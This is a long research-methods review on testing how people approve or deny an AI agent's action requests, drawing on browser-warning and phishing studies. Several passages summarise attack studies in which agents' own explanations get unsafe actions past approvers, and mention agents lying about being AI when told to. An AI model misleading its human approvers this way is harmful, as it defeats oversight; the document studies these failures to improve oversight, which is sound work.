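Software that detects AI writing is also unreliable for screening participants. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) had agents imitate real respondents across whole surveys. The best existing detectors, given one human and one AI respondent, would pick out the AI about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own method, which looks for patterns such as answers of unusually even length, achieved 75%. When set to wrongly flag 5%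 of human respondents, it caught 27.7% of the AI ones. At that setting, it would remove about 46 people and 22 AI respondents from a sample of 920 people and 80 AI respondents. The method also needs several written answers from each respondent, and approval studies mostly record clicks.

Simple requests may deter some AI use. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use by none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to answer without it, down from 4 of 50, but the difference could easily be chance (*p* is about 0.12 before correcting for multiple tests). In February 2026 they also tried three commercial browser agents on the survey. With the request, Claude and Gemini each completed none of their 30 attempts, and Perplexity completed 7. Across all versions of the survey, the agents said they were AI when asked in 61 of 63 completed attempts. Participants could instruct an agent to lie, and these products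 change quickly, but a request at the start and a question at the end take almost no effort to add.

Blocking copy and paste was less successful. When the researchers tested it on MTurk, 29.4% of participants gave irrelevant answers or answered open questions with only "yes" or "no". Researchers can learn more by recording copy, paste and tab-switching events without blocking them, provided that they tell participants about the recording.

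### Sampling the requests

Researchers can sample the agent's requests as carefully as they sample participants. They start by listing the requests, ideally from the agent's records, and group them by features that might change the display's effect. These include the tool, whether the user can reverse the action, and whether a violation is visible in the call itself or only in earlier steps. They then draw several requests from each group. Unsafe requests are usually too rare for a simple random sample to include many, so researchers have to oversample them or write new ones, and weight the results when estimating an overall rate.

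Variants of one scenario add much less information than new scenarios. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) used simulated approvers to test approval designs on 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack. When the agent wrote the prompt, 54% of the attacks succeeded. If all 609 cases were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 50% to 58%. But the cases came from only 26 attack tasks, and allowing for this widens the interval to 42% to 65%.

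### Repeated decisions by the same person

One person's decisions are related to each other. Someone who approves the first unsafe request without reading it will probably approve the second, so six answers from that person provide less information than one answer each from six people. If everyone in a study either approved all six requests or denied all six, each person's last five answers would add no information.

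A mixed-effects logistic model accounts for this by estimating how much people and scenarios vary. If *P* is the probability that a person approves a request:

log[*P* / (1 − *P*)] = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × card + *β*₂ × unsafe + *β*₃ × card × unsafe + *u* + *v*

Here "card" is 1 for people who see the card and 0 for those who see the log, and "unsafe" is 1 for unsafe requests and 0 for legitimate ones. The card's effect on the log-odds of approval is *β*₁ for legitimate requests and *β*₁ + *β*₃ for unsafe ones. The last two terms are random effects. Each person has a value of *u*, higher for people who approve readily, and each scenario has a value of *v*, higher for requests that people are more inclined to approve. The model assumes that *u* and *v* are normally distributed around zero and estimates the spread of each.

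Researchers can extend this basic version by letting the difference between unsafe and legitimate requests vary from person to person, as in the signal detection model. They can also let the card's effect vary between scenarios. Hossain and colleagues used only the basic random effects, so they assumed that changing the display shifts the log-odds equally in every scenario and that any observed differences in the shift are due to chance. If the benefit does differ between scenarios, their intervals are too narrow for conclusions about new scenarios.

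### How many people a study needs

A study's power is the probability that it will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. To compare unsafe approval rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of independent decisions needed for each display is about:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The value 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The formula gives 455 decisions for the unrounded rates observed with the log and the Ledger, which are about 32.5% and 24.2%.

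Repeated decisions increase this number by the design effect. With *m* unsafe requests per person and a correlation of *ρ* between any two decisions by the same person:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

With six unsafe requests and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2, which gives the 152 people per display already estimated for a short session. A correlation of 0.2 means individual approval rates would have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points around the 32.5% average. The required sample size depends heavily on the correlation, which a pilot can roughly estimate.

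| Within-person correlation | People per display |
|---|---|
| 0 | 76 |
| 0.1 | 114 |
| 0.2 | 152 |
| 0.4 | 228 |

Giving each person more requests reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. With 12 unsafe requests per person, the study would need 122 people per display, and adding more requests would never bring that number below 91.

By the same calculation, a study with 20 people per display, such as the Ledger study, has about a 17% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.3 points. It would need a true difference of about 23 points to reach 80% power. The Ledger study's inconclusive result is therefore weak evidence against the Ledger.

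Basing a new study's sample size on the observed 8.3-point difference is also risky, because the true difference could be much smaller. If it were half as large, the study would need about 637 people per display. It is better to base the sample size on the smallest difference that would change the team's decision. At $15 an hour, the rate Xu and Malkin paid, a 20-minute session costs $5 per person, so 152 people per display would cost about $1,520 for both displays, before platform fees.

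These figures also assume that the card's benefit is the same in every scenario. Suppose instead that it varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person judges six unsafe requests from a larger pool, shared out evenly. With 152 people per display, the power to detect an average benefit of 8.3 points across similar scenarios would be:

| Unsafe scenarios in the pool | Power |
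|---|---|
| 6 | 38% |
| 12 | 52% |
| 24 | 64% |
| 60 | 73% |

Recruiting more people cannot make up for too few scenarios. With six scenarios, statistical power would stay near 50% no matter how many people took part. Writing another 18 scenarios may therefore be a better use of money than doubling the number of participants.

For a complicated design, researchers can estimate power by simulation. They generate many datasets from the mixed-effects model, analyse each as planned, and count how often the analysis detects the effect.

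### Showing that legitimate approvals do not fall too far

A small study can easily miss a large fall in legitimate approvals, so finding no significant difference does not show that a display preserves them. In a non-inferiority test, researchers set the largest acceptable fall, called the margin, before collecting data. With a margin of five percentage points, the display passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lies above −5 points.

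The sample-size formula is similar, but the denominator is now the distance between the margin and the true fall:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (margin − true fall)²

To show that the card lowers approval of legitimate requests by less than five percentage points, a study needs about 687 independent decisions per display if the true approval rate is 87.5% with both displays. That is 229 people per display if each person judges six legitimate requests and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. If the card actually lowers approval by 1.7 points, as observed for the Ledger, the gap between the true fall and the five-point margin shrinks to 3.3 points, and the study needs about 544 people per display. Hossain and colleagues had far fewer participants, and state that they cannot claim to have preserved legitimate approvals within five points.

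A team that wants to show both results needs enough people to make passing both tests likely. If there is no true fall in legitimate approvals, 229 people per display give about 93% power for the test of unsafe approvals and 80% for the non-inferiority test of legitimate approvals. The chance of passing both is then between 73% and 80%, depending on how the two results are related. With 307 people per display, it is at least 88%.

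A five-point margin may be too generous. If 1% of requests are unsafe, then by the break-even formula a five-point fall in legitimate approvals would cancel out the 8.3-point improvement unless an unsafe approval did at least 59 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. Researchers should choose the margin based on how much harm each error does in the product they are studying. A stricter margin requires more people, and halving it to 2.5 points would quadruple the sample if the true fall is zero.

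### Exclusions, preregistration and multiple comparisons

Excluding participants can undo random assignment if the display affects who is excluded. Suppose researchers remove everyone who fails a comprehension question after the task. A confusing log would cause more failures than a clear card, so the remaining log group would contain a larger share of careful readers and the log would look better than it is. Excluding people who used AI could cause the same problem, since people with a long log have more reason to paste it into a chatbot. Researchers should do as much screening as possible before assignment, report exclusions for each display, and repeat the main analysis with everyone they assigned.

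Older screening rules should be re-examined. Tang and colleagues advised against attention checks on Prolific because the checks lengthened surveys without bringing the results closer to Pew's, but the team collected its data before the release of ChatGPT. Removing the fastest participants may not catch AI users. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected AI users took a median of 606.5 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, although the difference was not statistically significant. A multiple-choice comprehension check still helped identify some poor data. Of the suspected AI users, 67.4% answered it correctly, compared with 90.9% of the others. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest.

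Researchers should preregister these rules, along with the label for each request, the main comparison, the statistical model, the sample size and the rule for stopping recruitment. If researchers test the results at five evenly spaced points and stop as soon as one test is significant at the 5% level, their chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. When researchers add people to one condition partway through, as Yan did, the results are easier to interpret if the preregistered plan allowed for it.

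Testing many differences creates a similar risk. Four displays form six pairs, and comparing every pair on six outcomes takes 36 tests. If no display had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 84%. Naming one main comparison in advance avoids most of this risk. For the other comparisons, researchers can use Holm's correction. With *k* tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 0.05/*k* to count as significant, the next smallest below 0.05/(*k* − 1), and so on until one fails.

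Researchers do not need to correct for multiple tests when a claim requires both tests to succeed, such as fewer unsafe approvals and a non-inferior rate of legitimate ones, because the second requirement only makes a false claim less likely. A correction can mislead when researchers hope to find no difference, because it makes significance harder to reach. Tang and colleagues left it out because it would have made their online samples look more like the public.

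### Language models as stand-in approvers

Language models can judge thousands of approval requests cheaply. Kodathala and colleagues gave 34 requests to 15 models in three display conditions and collected 6,120 decisions for $8.48. The models refused 30% of the unsafe requests when shown only the agent's description, and 98% when shown a card generated from the actual call.

They also refused 16% of the legitimate requests shown on the card. Their stated reasons revealed a flaw in the materials. To avoid real content, the researchers had filled messages and files with text such as "report placeholder", and 88 of the 103 refusals cited this text. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. Human participants might have objected too, and finding the flaw in an inexpensive pilot can prevent a failed study. Piloting with models can also reveal missing facts, mismatched labels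 and comprehension questions with more than one reasonable answer.

The models' approval rates are not evidence about people, as Kodathala and colleagues state. A model reads the whole card each time and has no other work to get back to. The result can also depend on what stands in for people. The same researchers programmed a simulated approver to treat the agent's explanation as true whenever the card included one. In a separate set of tests, this approver let 54% of attacks through with the explanation and 5% without it. For the language models, removing the explanation changed at most 2 of 34 decisions. Only a study with people could show whether the simulated approver or the language models behave more like human approvers.

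Running a model more times does not make it a better sample of people. When the researchers asked each model about the same request three times, its answers agreed on at least 91% of items, so 1,000 runs would estimate that model's behavior precisely but give no information about how much people differ. Using such data to estimate the within-person correlation or the spread between participants would lead to a study of the wrong size.

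The strong response to the card also shows how AI answers could distort an online experiment. Suppose 8% of the participants in each group secretly had models with those refusal rates answer for them, and the display had no effect on anyone else. Unsafe approvals would still appear to fall by 5.4 points when the card replaced the agent's description. If the models instead answered the same way with both displays, a real difference of 8.3 points would appear as only 7.7.

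## Making study decisions resemble real ones

Even the right participants may not decide as they would at work. A participant who presses "Allow" on the auditor request sends nothing to anyone and usually earns the same fee whatever they choose. That could make participants more careless than usual. They could also be more suspicious than usual if the study is obviously about unsafe agents.

### What has to match

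Ecological validity is the degree to which behaviour in a study matches behaviour in the real setting it represents. External validity is broader and includes whether a result also holds for other people, actions, products and times. A study that observed one firm's accountants answering their own agent's requests would have high ecological validity, but its results might not apply to people booking holidays. A laboratory experiment could produce the same result in ten countries without showing whether anyone behaves that way outside a laboratory.

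Visual realism is how closely the study's screen resembles the product's. Even an exact copy of an approval prompt is of little use if participants have no reason to care about the file the agent's action would affect.

Five parts of the situation probably matter more than its appearance.

| Part | The auditor request at work | The same request in a typical study |
|---|---|---|
| Whose task it is | The user needs the invoices reconciled | The researcher wrote the task |
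| What can be lost | A supplier's trust, perhaps a contract | Nothing, or a small bonus |
| Stated subject | Invoices | Often the safety of AI agents |
| Time pressure | Other work is waiting | The participant wants to finish the session |
| Chance to check facts | Open the file, ask a colleague | Read what is on the screen |

Study designers can easily forget to give participants a way to check facts. If participants can't open report.csv, the study measures what they infer from the display. In a product with attachment previews, some of them would look at the rows instead.

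Time pressure is difficult to imitate. A countdown beside the buttons makes people hurry, but it also draws attention to the decision. A second task, such as answering messages while the agent works, gives people a reason to hurry that is unrelated to the approval prompt.

### Reasons to approve and reasons to refuse

Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues (2007), in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators*, simulated attacks on people who were banking online and listed ways their study could have erred in either direction.

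Some features of the study may have made participants less careful than usual. The sessions took place in university classrooms, which may have felt safe, and the consent form promised that the researchers would not record sensitive information. Participants could stop at any time and keep their $25, but some may have felt obliged to finish.

Other features of the study may have made participants more careful. They knew that researchers were observing them and may have guessed that the study was about security. They also had less reason to log in than someone with a bill to pay that day.

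Participants in an approval study may assume that no university would let an agent do real damage, and approve everything. Or they may decide that a researcher who keeps asking about an agent's actions must have hidden something in them, and refuse whatever looks odd. Psychologists call the second kind of response a demand effect, a change in behaviour caused by guessing what the study is about or what the researcher hopes to see. The first response raises the unsafe approval rate and the second lowers it, so researchers can't work out the overall bias by reasoning alone.

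### Role-players and account holders

Schechter and colleagues measured part of this bias directly. They divided 67 customers of one bank into three groups. The first group played a doctor doing his banking with a test account. The second played the same role but was also told that the doctor cared about keeping his password safe. The third logged in to their own accounts.

Everyone used the bank's real website. While they looked up details such as the date of their last statement, software on the laptop introduced three signs of an attack, each more obvious than the last:

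- The browser's signs of a secure connection disappeared. All 63 people with usable data entered their passwords.
- A maintenance notice replaced the personal picture that the bank had told customers to look for. Of 60 people, 58 entered their passwords, and the two who refused were both using their own accounts.
- A full-page browser warning advised people not to continue. Here the groups differed.

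| Group | Entered the password despite the warning page |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| Role-play with the paragraph about security | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| Own account | 8 of 22 (36%) |

People took more care with their own accounts, which supports the idea that fictional stakes lead to more approvals, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Schechter and colleagues scored each person by how many signs they ignored. The own-account group's scores did not differ significantly from those of the plain role-play group (*p* = 0.184), but they did differ significantly from those of the security-minded role-players (*p* = 0.038) and of both role-playing groups combined (*p* = 0.037). For the warning page alone, a simple 95% confidence interval for the gap between plain role-play and own accounts runs from −11 to 50 percentage points, where a positive gap means the role-players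 ignored the warning more often.

The researchers excluded three people in the own-account group who reported entering their passwords after the warning, because the software had recorded no password for them. If they did enter their passwords, 11 of 25 account holders (44%) ignored the warning. The gap between account holders and all role-players would then shrink from 26 percentage points to 19, and a simple confidence interval for the gap would include zero. If they did not, the gap would grow to 31 points.

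Using real accounts also changes who takes part. Three people refused to sign the consent form because of concerns about their banking data, and five others said they had forgotten their passwords or the answers to their security questions. Schechter and colleagues note that some of those five may have been protecting their privacy. The study therefore probably missed the most cautious customers, and a request to connect an agent to a real mailbox might put off many more people.

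Role-play probably raises unsafe approvals, but the size of the increase in this study should not be subtracted from another study's results. All three groups saw the same website, so the study also shows why visual realism is not enough to make study decisions resemble real ones.

### When low stakes distort a comparison

A design team may not mind if a study overstates every approval rate, as long as it still identifies the better display. Schechter and colleagues similarly suggest that role-play may be useful when each group acts out the same scenario with a different security measure. This comparison works if role-play affects responses to every display equally.

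An experiment on browser warnings gives a reason for doubt. In *Crying Wolf*, Sunshine, Egelman and colleagues (2009) assigned 100 people to five warnings, 20 to each. Three of the warnings came from existing browsers, and the researchers designed the other two. The warnings appeared when a browser could not confirm a website's identity. Each person saw the warning when trying to visit their own bank's website and a university library's catalogue, and could complete either task another way. The table shows how many people ignored the warning and used the site.

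| Warning | Own bank | Library catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| New design, one page | 45% | 80% |
| New design, several pages | 60% | 95% |

People had much more to lose at the bank's site than at the library's, but with the older Firefox 2 warning, this made almost no difference to how many continued. With the new one-page warning, 45% continued to the bank and 80% to the library, so people seem to have weighed the warning against what they were risking.

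If the researchers had tested only the library site, the one-page design would have beaten Firefox 2 by 15 percentage points, instead of the 45 it managed at the bank. It would also have looked worse than Firefox 3, since 80% of people bypassed it at the library, compared with 60% for Firefox 3. At the bank, it did slightly better than Firefox 3. With 20 people per warning, chance could explain either of the differences from Firefox 3. But the pattern makes sense, because explaining a danger helps only people who have something to protect, while a warning that is tedious to bypass, as Firefox 3's was, stops people at any site.

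An approval card may work like the one-page design. If its "Data" field helps only people who care about the data, a role-play study will underestimate the field's benefit. Researchers can test this by including requests with high and low stakes for the participant and reporting the difference between displays at each level of stakes.

In *On the Challenges in Usable Security Lab Studies* (2011), Sotirakopoulos, Hawkey and Beznosov tried to replicate the experiment, but let people use their preferred browser and recruited a more representative sample. Participants often acted differently in the laboratory from how they said they would in everyday life. They attributed the difference to the laboratory and the security it offered.

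This directly supports the idea that people trust the experimenter, but the evidence is the participants' own explanations. Someone who has just ignored a warning has a motive to say that they would normally be more careful. Records of real browsing avoid this problem, and in *Alice in Warningland* people continued through only a third of Firefox's warnings of this type.

### Guessing what the study is about

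Evidence is mixed on whether a security theme makes people more cautious. Schechter and colleagues describe an eye-tracking study by Whalen and Inkpen in which many participants did not check whether a page was secure until the researchers told them to behave securely. Some explained that they had not checked because the data was not theirs. A direct instruction therefore seems to change what people look at.

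A hint about security may have much less effect. In the bank experiment, more people ignored the warning when their role included a concern for security (71% compared with 56%). The difference could easily be due to chance, as the data are compatible with anything from a 17-point fall to a 47-point rise in the share who ignored it. Schechter and colleagues suggest that the paragraph describing this concern was too subtle, or that it made people more aware of playing a part.

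Even clear instructions to protect security don't prevent every mistake. In another study, participants played John Smith's personal assistant. They were told to protect his passwords and given a tutorial on a toolbar that detects fake websites, but the fake sites still fooled them 34% of the time.

Critics of the bank experiment thought that taking part in research had made people less careful. andrewpatrick.ca's *Commentary on new usable security research* argues that the researchers didn't understand the psychology of research participation, and that their results therefore overestimate real-world rates of careless behavior. The same objection applies to an approval study in which the researcher gives someone a task and watches whether they finish it.

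In *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2020), Kaiser, Wei and colleagues concealed their interest in warnings by telling 40 students that the study was about research habits and search engines. Each student played an academic looking up four facts, and could get each fact from either of two named websites. Two of the four searches showed a warning, either beside a search result or as a full page that interrupted the student.

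The second website let students finish without ignoring the warning, but it may have made caution too easy. Students routinely ignored the warnings beside search results, but often went elsewhere when they saw a full-page warning. In a follow-up with 238 crowd workers, neither understanding the warning nor fearing harm appeared to explain this effect, and Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people may have been avoiding the inconvenience of the warning.

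Denying an agent's request should take participants about as much work as it would in the product. If a participant refuses to let the agent email the auditor, they should have to write the email themselves or give the agent a new instruction. If "Deny" just brings up the next request, a tired participant can click it to get through the study.

Researchers can also measure the demand effect by randomising the study's description. Half the participants might read that the study is about working with AI assistants, and the other half that it is about spotting unsafe actions. If the card beats the log by a similar margin in both groups, the description probably has little effect on the comparison.

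### Supervising an agent on manipulative websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied how people supervise an agent. Dark patterns are interface designs that manipulate people, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked. The researchers built 16 shopping, social media and video websites, each with one dark pattern. Each of the 22 participants completed the tasks on eight sites themselves and supervised Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser, on the other eight. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about dark patterns.

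Across the 16 tasks, participants avoided the manipulation an average of 85% of the time when supervising and 72% when working alone. Tang and colleagues state that supervision helped in 14 tasks, but their table shows higher avoidance in 10, no change in four and lower avoidance in two. Each percentage in that table comes from only about 11 people.

Much of this success may be due to the agent. In an earlier test without supervision, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 dark patterns and stopped to ask for confirmation on the other five. The table below groups the published results accordingly.

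| What Operator did when unsupervised | People alone | People supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Avoided the manipulation (11 tasks) | 90% | 98% |
| Stopped to ask (5 tasks) | 33% | 54% |

In the first group, someone who watched passively would probably have succeeded. The second group is closer to a test of approval decisions, and there people failed to avoid nearly half of the manipulations. On the site that misleadingly implied people had to register, they succeeded less often when supervising (25%) than when acting alone (40%).

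The study's design could have affected these figures. Participants used fictional personal details, so they risked nothing by sharing them and had less reason to refuse. They also watched a recording, and letting it play counted as approval. Someone who was slow to react or still reading the agent's plan could have approved an action without making a decision.

Participants also lost little by refusing. They could skip a task if they disliked what the agent was doing and still earn $25 an hour, whereas at home, stopping the agent from buying rubbish bags would have left them without the bags. Tang and colleagues report that people often ended a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them.

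As in HAT-Lab, the questionnaire after each task may have made people suspicious of the next task, because it asked about the site's design and whether they had noticed anything manipulative. The order of tasks and conditions varied, so this should not favour either condition much, but it could have raised avoidance in both.

Recordings also limit what people can check. Participants said they noticed no dark pattern in 66% of supervised tasks and 59% of those they did alone, and several admitted looking only at the product the agent had chosen. Tang and colleagues attribute this to narrowed attention. The recordings probably contributed too, since they showed only what the agent opened. One participant accepted the agent's choice, later went back to the website, and decided the bags might be too small. A live session in which people can take over the browser would show how often they look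 further without a reminder.

### Four ways to set up the decision

Researchers can move an approval study closer to real use in several ways, and each one leaves some bias.

| Method | What the participant does | Bias that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer role-play | Judges a series of requests for an imagined user | Nothing to lose, but full attention on the requests |
| Goal-directed simulation | Completes an assigned job with an agent that sometimes asks for approval | Fictional losses and a strong wish to finish |
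| Own task in a sandbox | Gives the agent a real errand in an isolated copy of their files | Cautious people decline, and those who take part may feel safe |
| Payment tied to outcomes | Earns or loses money according to what the agent does | The payments determine how cautious people are |

The Cumulative Consent Ledger study used reviewer role-play, which is inexpensive to run and gives every participant identical requests. But participants have nothing to do except approve or deny requests, and nobody is waiting for the invoices, so they may read a log far more carefully than they would at work. They also have no stake in the outcome, which may make them less careful, so the two biases may partly cancel out.

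In a goal-directed simulation, the participant has a task to complete besides the approval decision. HAT-Lab used this design because Li and colleagues expected abstract security puzzles to make people suspicious. For the auditor request, a participant might have 20 minutes to reconcile a set of invoices and answer a supplier's question. The approval prompt then interrupts work that they want to finish. This reproduces the temptation to click "Allow" better than role-play does, although participants may care more about finishing than they would at work because the researcher asked them to.

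Participants who work on their own tasks have knowledge that no briefing can supply. Someone who asks an agent to send two tax documents to their accountant already knows which other files in the folder are private. But everyone's files are different, so participants no longer see matching requests. A researcher can solve much of this problem by scripting the violation so that the same rule makes the action unsafe for everyone. The agent attaches the two correct documents and a third file from the folder, one the participant has already marked as private. In the legitimate version, it attaches only the two documents.

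Participants who know that the study runs in a sandbox, and that no email can leave it, have little to fear from a wrong decision. If they believe that emails can be sent, the researcher must later correct that false impression.

A sensible sequence is to use role-play to eliminate confusing displays, run the main experiment as a goal-directed simulation, and then repeat the central comparison with a smaller group doing their own tasks. The last study would be too small to show that the display works equally well in both settings, but it could still reveal a serious problem, such as people never opening a section of the card that participants in the simulation had relied on.

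### Paying for good decisions

Money can replace some of the missing stakes. Schechter and colleagues suggested incentives for secure behaviour as a subject for future research. The main difficulty is that the researcher's choice of payments also determines how cautious a sensible participant should be.

Suppose a participant gains *b* for each legitimate action that runs and loses *k* for each unsafe one. If they think that the probability of a request being unsafe is *q*, approving it is worth (1 − *q*)*b* − *qk* on average, and refusing is worth nothing. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible will approve when:

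*q* < *b* / (*b* + *k*)

If participants gain 10 cents for approving a legitimate action and lose 10 cents for approving an illegitimate one, they should approve anything that is more likely than not to be legitimate. If the loss is 50 cents, they should refuse once the risk passes about 17%, and if it is $10, once the risk passes 1%. The payments in a paid study therefore partly determine its unsafe approval rate, because they shift what signal detection theory calls the criterion. Researchers can still compare displays under the same payments, ideally repeating the comparison with a second penalty to see whether the same display does better under both.

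Payments also affect how long people spend checking. Suppose checking a request catches 60% of violations, each violation a participant approves costs them $5, and the alternative is to approve without looking. If 1% of requests are unsafe, a check saves 3 cents on average, which makes it worth about 7 seconds of time to someone earning $15 an hour. If half are unsafe, a check saves $1.50 and is worth 6 minutes. A study that combines large penalties with frequent violations gives people a strong reason to read everything, which ordinary users don't have.

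If researchers announce a penalty for unsafe approvals, participants also learn that some requests are unsafe. Researchers can reveal less by basing the bonus on the quality of the finished job. Participants might be told that the bonus depends on meeting the client's requirements, including that the auditor receives only totals. Those who approve sending the raw rows then lose money because they broke a client requirement, which is also why the mistake would matter at work. Any loss should come out of the bonus, so that everyone still receives at least the promised fee.

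### Concealment, consent and debriefing

An approval study usually has to hide the fact that the agent will make an unsafe request, because participants who know this will look for one. Leaving out this detail is easier to justify than lying about it. A consent form can say that participants will work with an AI assistant and that the researchers will record their decisions, without adding that some requests break the instructions.

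The bank experiment followed this approach. The consent form told participants that the researchers would observe their actions but did not mention passwords. Ethics boards at Harvard and MIT reviewed the plan, which allowed the researchers to deceive participants only by making them feel less secure than they were. Under the same rule, researchers studying agents may let a participant believe that an email has gone to the wrong person when the system has held it back. They may never tell participants that they are working in a safe copy of their mailbox when the agent can reach the real one.

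People behave more naturally when researchers don't ask for their consent, but they can resent being studied this way. Schechter and colleagues describe a study in which Jagatic and colleagues sent students fake emails that appeared to come from friends. 72% of the recipients responded, compared with 16% of those who received messages from a stranger. The students had not agreed to take part, and many were angry and felt violated.

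Jakobsson and Ratkiewicz found a way to reduce the risk, but acting without consent still needs to be justified. They sent members of an auction site messages that looked like fraud, but people had to log in to the real site to reply. The researchers could therefore count responses, which averaged 11%, without handling any passwords. An approval study can likewise make a harmless action look unauthorised. For example, the agent might ask to send a file that has an alarming name but contains only blank pages.

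In the debriefing at the end of their study, Schechter and colleagues explained its purpose, the simulated attacks and the precautions, and told participants how to protect themselves from real attacks. In an agent study, participants also need to know which actions actually ran, so that nobody leaves wrongly believing that their tax documents went to a stranger. Researchers should also tell participants that the request was designed to be easy to miss, and give them the chance to withdraw their data.

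Before the debriefing, researchers should ask participants an open question about what they thought the study was testing, because many people asked afterwards will say they knew all along. The answers can show how well the concealment worked. Researchers should still keep participants who guessed in the main analysis, since a card that makes violations more visible may also lead more people to guess.

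### Protecting real accounts

Studies with real accounts need technical safeguards as well as a consent form. In the bank experiment, the connection to the bank looked insecure, but the laptop's software kept it encrypted and checked that the bank's site was genuine. The software recorded whether someone submitted a password but not the password itself. Participants sat alone where the researchers could not see their screens and reported only whether a figure, such as the pence in their balance, was odd or even.

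Studies with fictional accounts need the same precautions. A few role-players forgot their instructions and logged in to their own bank accounts. A participant in an agent study might paste a real address or sign in to a personal mailbox, so the system should block outside accounts or protect whatever people enter.

The best place for a safeguard in an agent study is between the tool call and the service that would run it. The study's software can record the participant's decision, discard the action and report that it succeeded. Files should be copies that the researchers delete at the end. The agent should follow a script, because a live model might take an unplanned harmful action and would make different requests to different participants.

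Participants can consent only for themselves, but a real mailbox contains messages from colleagues, relatives and doctors who know nothing about the study, and a folder of invoices contains suppliers' prices. Researchers can ask participants to choose a few files that involve nobody else, or analyse everything on the participant's own computer and collect only the decisions and their timing. Letting participants choose the files reduces realism a little, because they may pick ones they wouldn't mind losing.

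## Comparing study results with behaviour in deployed products

Even in a realistic study, people may decide differently than they would in a product they use every day. Browser warnings are the best case for checking this, because researchers have tested similar warnings both in laboratories and in ordinary use.

### Browser warnings in ordinary use

*Alice in Warningland* used telemetry, the usage data that browsers send back to their makers, to count 25,405,944 warnings that people saw in Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The warnings were about sites that spread malicious software (malware), phishing sites that trick people into giving away passwords, and sites whose identity the browser could not confirm (certificate warnings). The table shows the click-through rate, the share of warnings that people ignored.

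| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Laboratory studies of earlier Firefox certificate warnings, which had the same layout but different wording, found click-through rates of 55% to 80%. People therefore seem to have been more careful in real life, which fits the earlier evidence that participants feel safe in a laboratory. But the gap is not an exact measure of the laboratory's effect, because the wording had changed and the Firefox figure comes from 10,976 warnings shown to users of pre-release versions who had agreed to share data. Participants in the laboratory studies also all visited the same few websites, while the telemetry covers whatever sites people were trying to visit.

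Field data can mislead depending on what is counted. Firefox's first count gave a click-through rate of 4.3% for certificate warnings, because it included warnings inside small frames embedded in other pages, where people may not have noticed them. Counting only full-page warnings raised the rate to 33.0%. An agent's developer could make the same mistake by counting prompts that appear in a window the user isn't looking at.

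Remembered decisions also distort the rate. By default, Firefox remembered a decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turned back from one suspicious site and visited another nine times would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome. "Always allow" buttons in agents cause the same problem. A person who refuses one command and approves ten of another kind has an approval rate of 91%. If they choose "Always allow" for the first of those ten, the agent still runs all ten, but the rate is 50%.

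For such reasons, a difference in user behaviour between two products is weak evidence about their displays. Chrome blocked some important sites outright when their certificates failed, so its users saw fewer of the warnings they would be most likely to heed. *Alice in Warningland* estimates that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-percentage-point gap between Chrome and Firefox in how often users continued past warnings. When Google later showed a copy of Firefox's warning in Chrome, users heeded 44% of warnings, compared with nearly 70% in Firefox itself.

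### A redesign that changed behaviour more than understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes an attempt to make Chrome's certificate warning clearer and more persuasive. The researchers first tested the warning's text in one-question surveys, which collected 7,537 responses. When asked what might happen if they ignored the warning while checking email, 49.2% of people shown the new text correctly chose "A hacker might read your email", compared with 37.7% of those shown the old text. The question had only two possible answers, so people shown the new text did no better than if they had guessed. The new text also did not help people identify which data was at risk.

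The researchers then randomly assigned some users of pre-release Chrome to one of four warnings for a month. The new design gave the safe choice a bright blue button and hid the link to continue behind the word "Advanced". Adherence is the share of warnings after which users did not continue.

| Text | Design | Warnings shown | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,551 | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 4,075 | 32.1% |
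| New | New, grey background | 4,633 | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 4,528 | 53.3% |

The new text alone added 1.2 percentage points, and the grey design added another 26.2. The design therefore changed what people did, but there is little evidence that they understood the danger better. The survey respondents and the Chrome users were different people, so the study cannot show whether those who understood the warning were more likely to heed it.

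Felt and colleagues also could not tell which warnings signalled real attacks. Many certificate warnings are false alarms caused by badly configured websites, so some of the people who turned back were avoiding a safe site. In signal detection terms, the design made people more cautious, but the data cannot show whether it made them better at telling attacks from false alarms. This is less of a problem for the malware figures, because nearly all malware warnings are correct and ignoring one is usually a mistake.

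### Quieter prompts and missing answers

A missing approval can be as ambiguous as an approval. Chrome sometimes replaces a website's request to send notifications or see the user's location with a small label in the address bar. A randomised test on 40 million users found that the label reduced unnecessary refusals and dismissals by up to 30%, while lowering the rate at which people granted permission by less than 5%.

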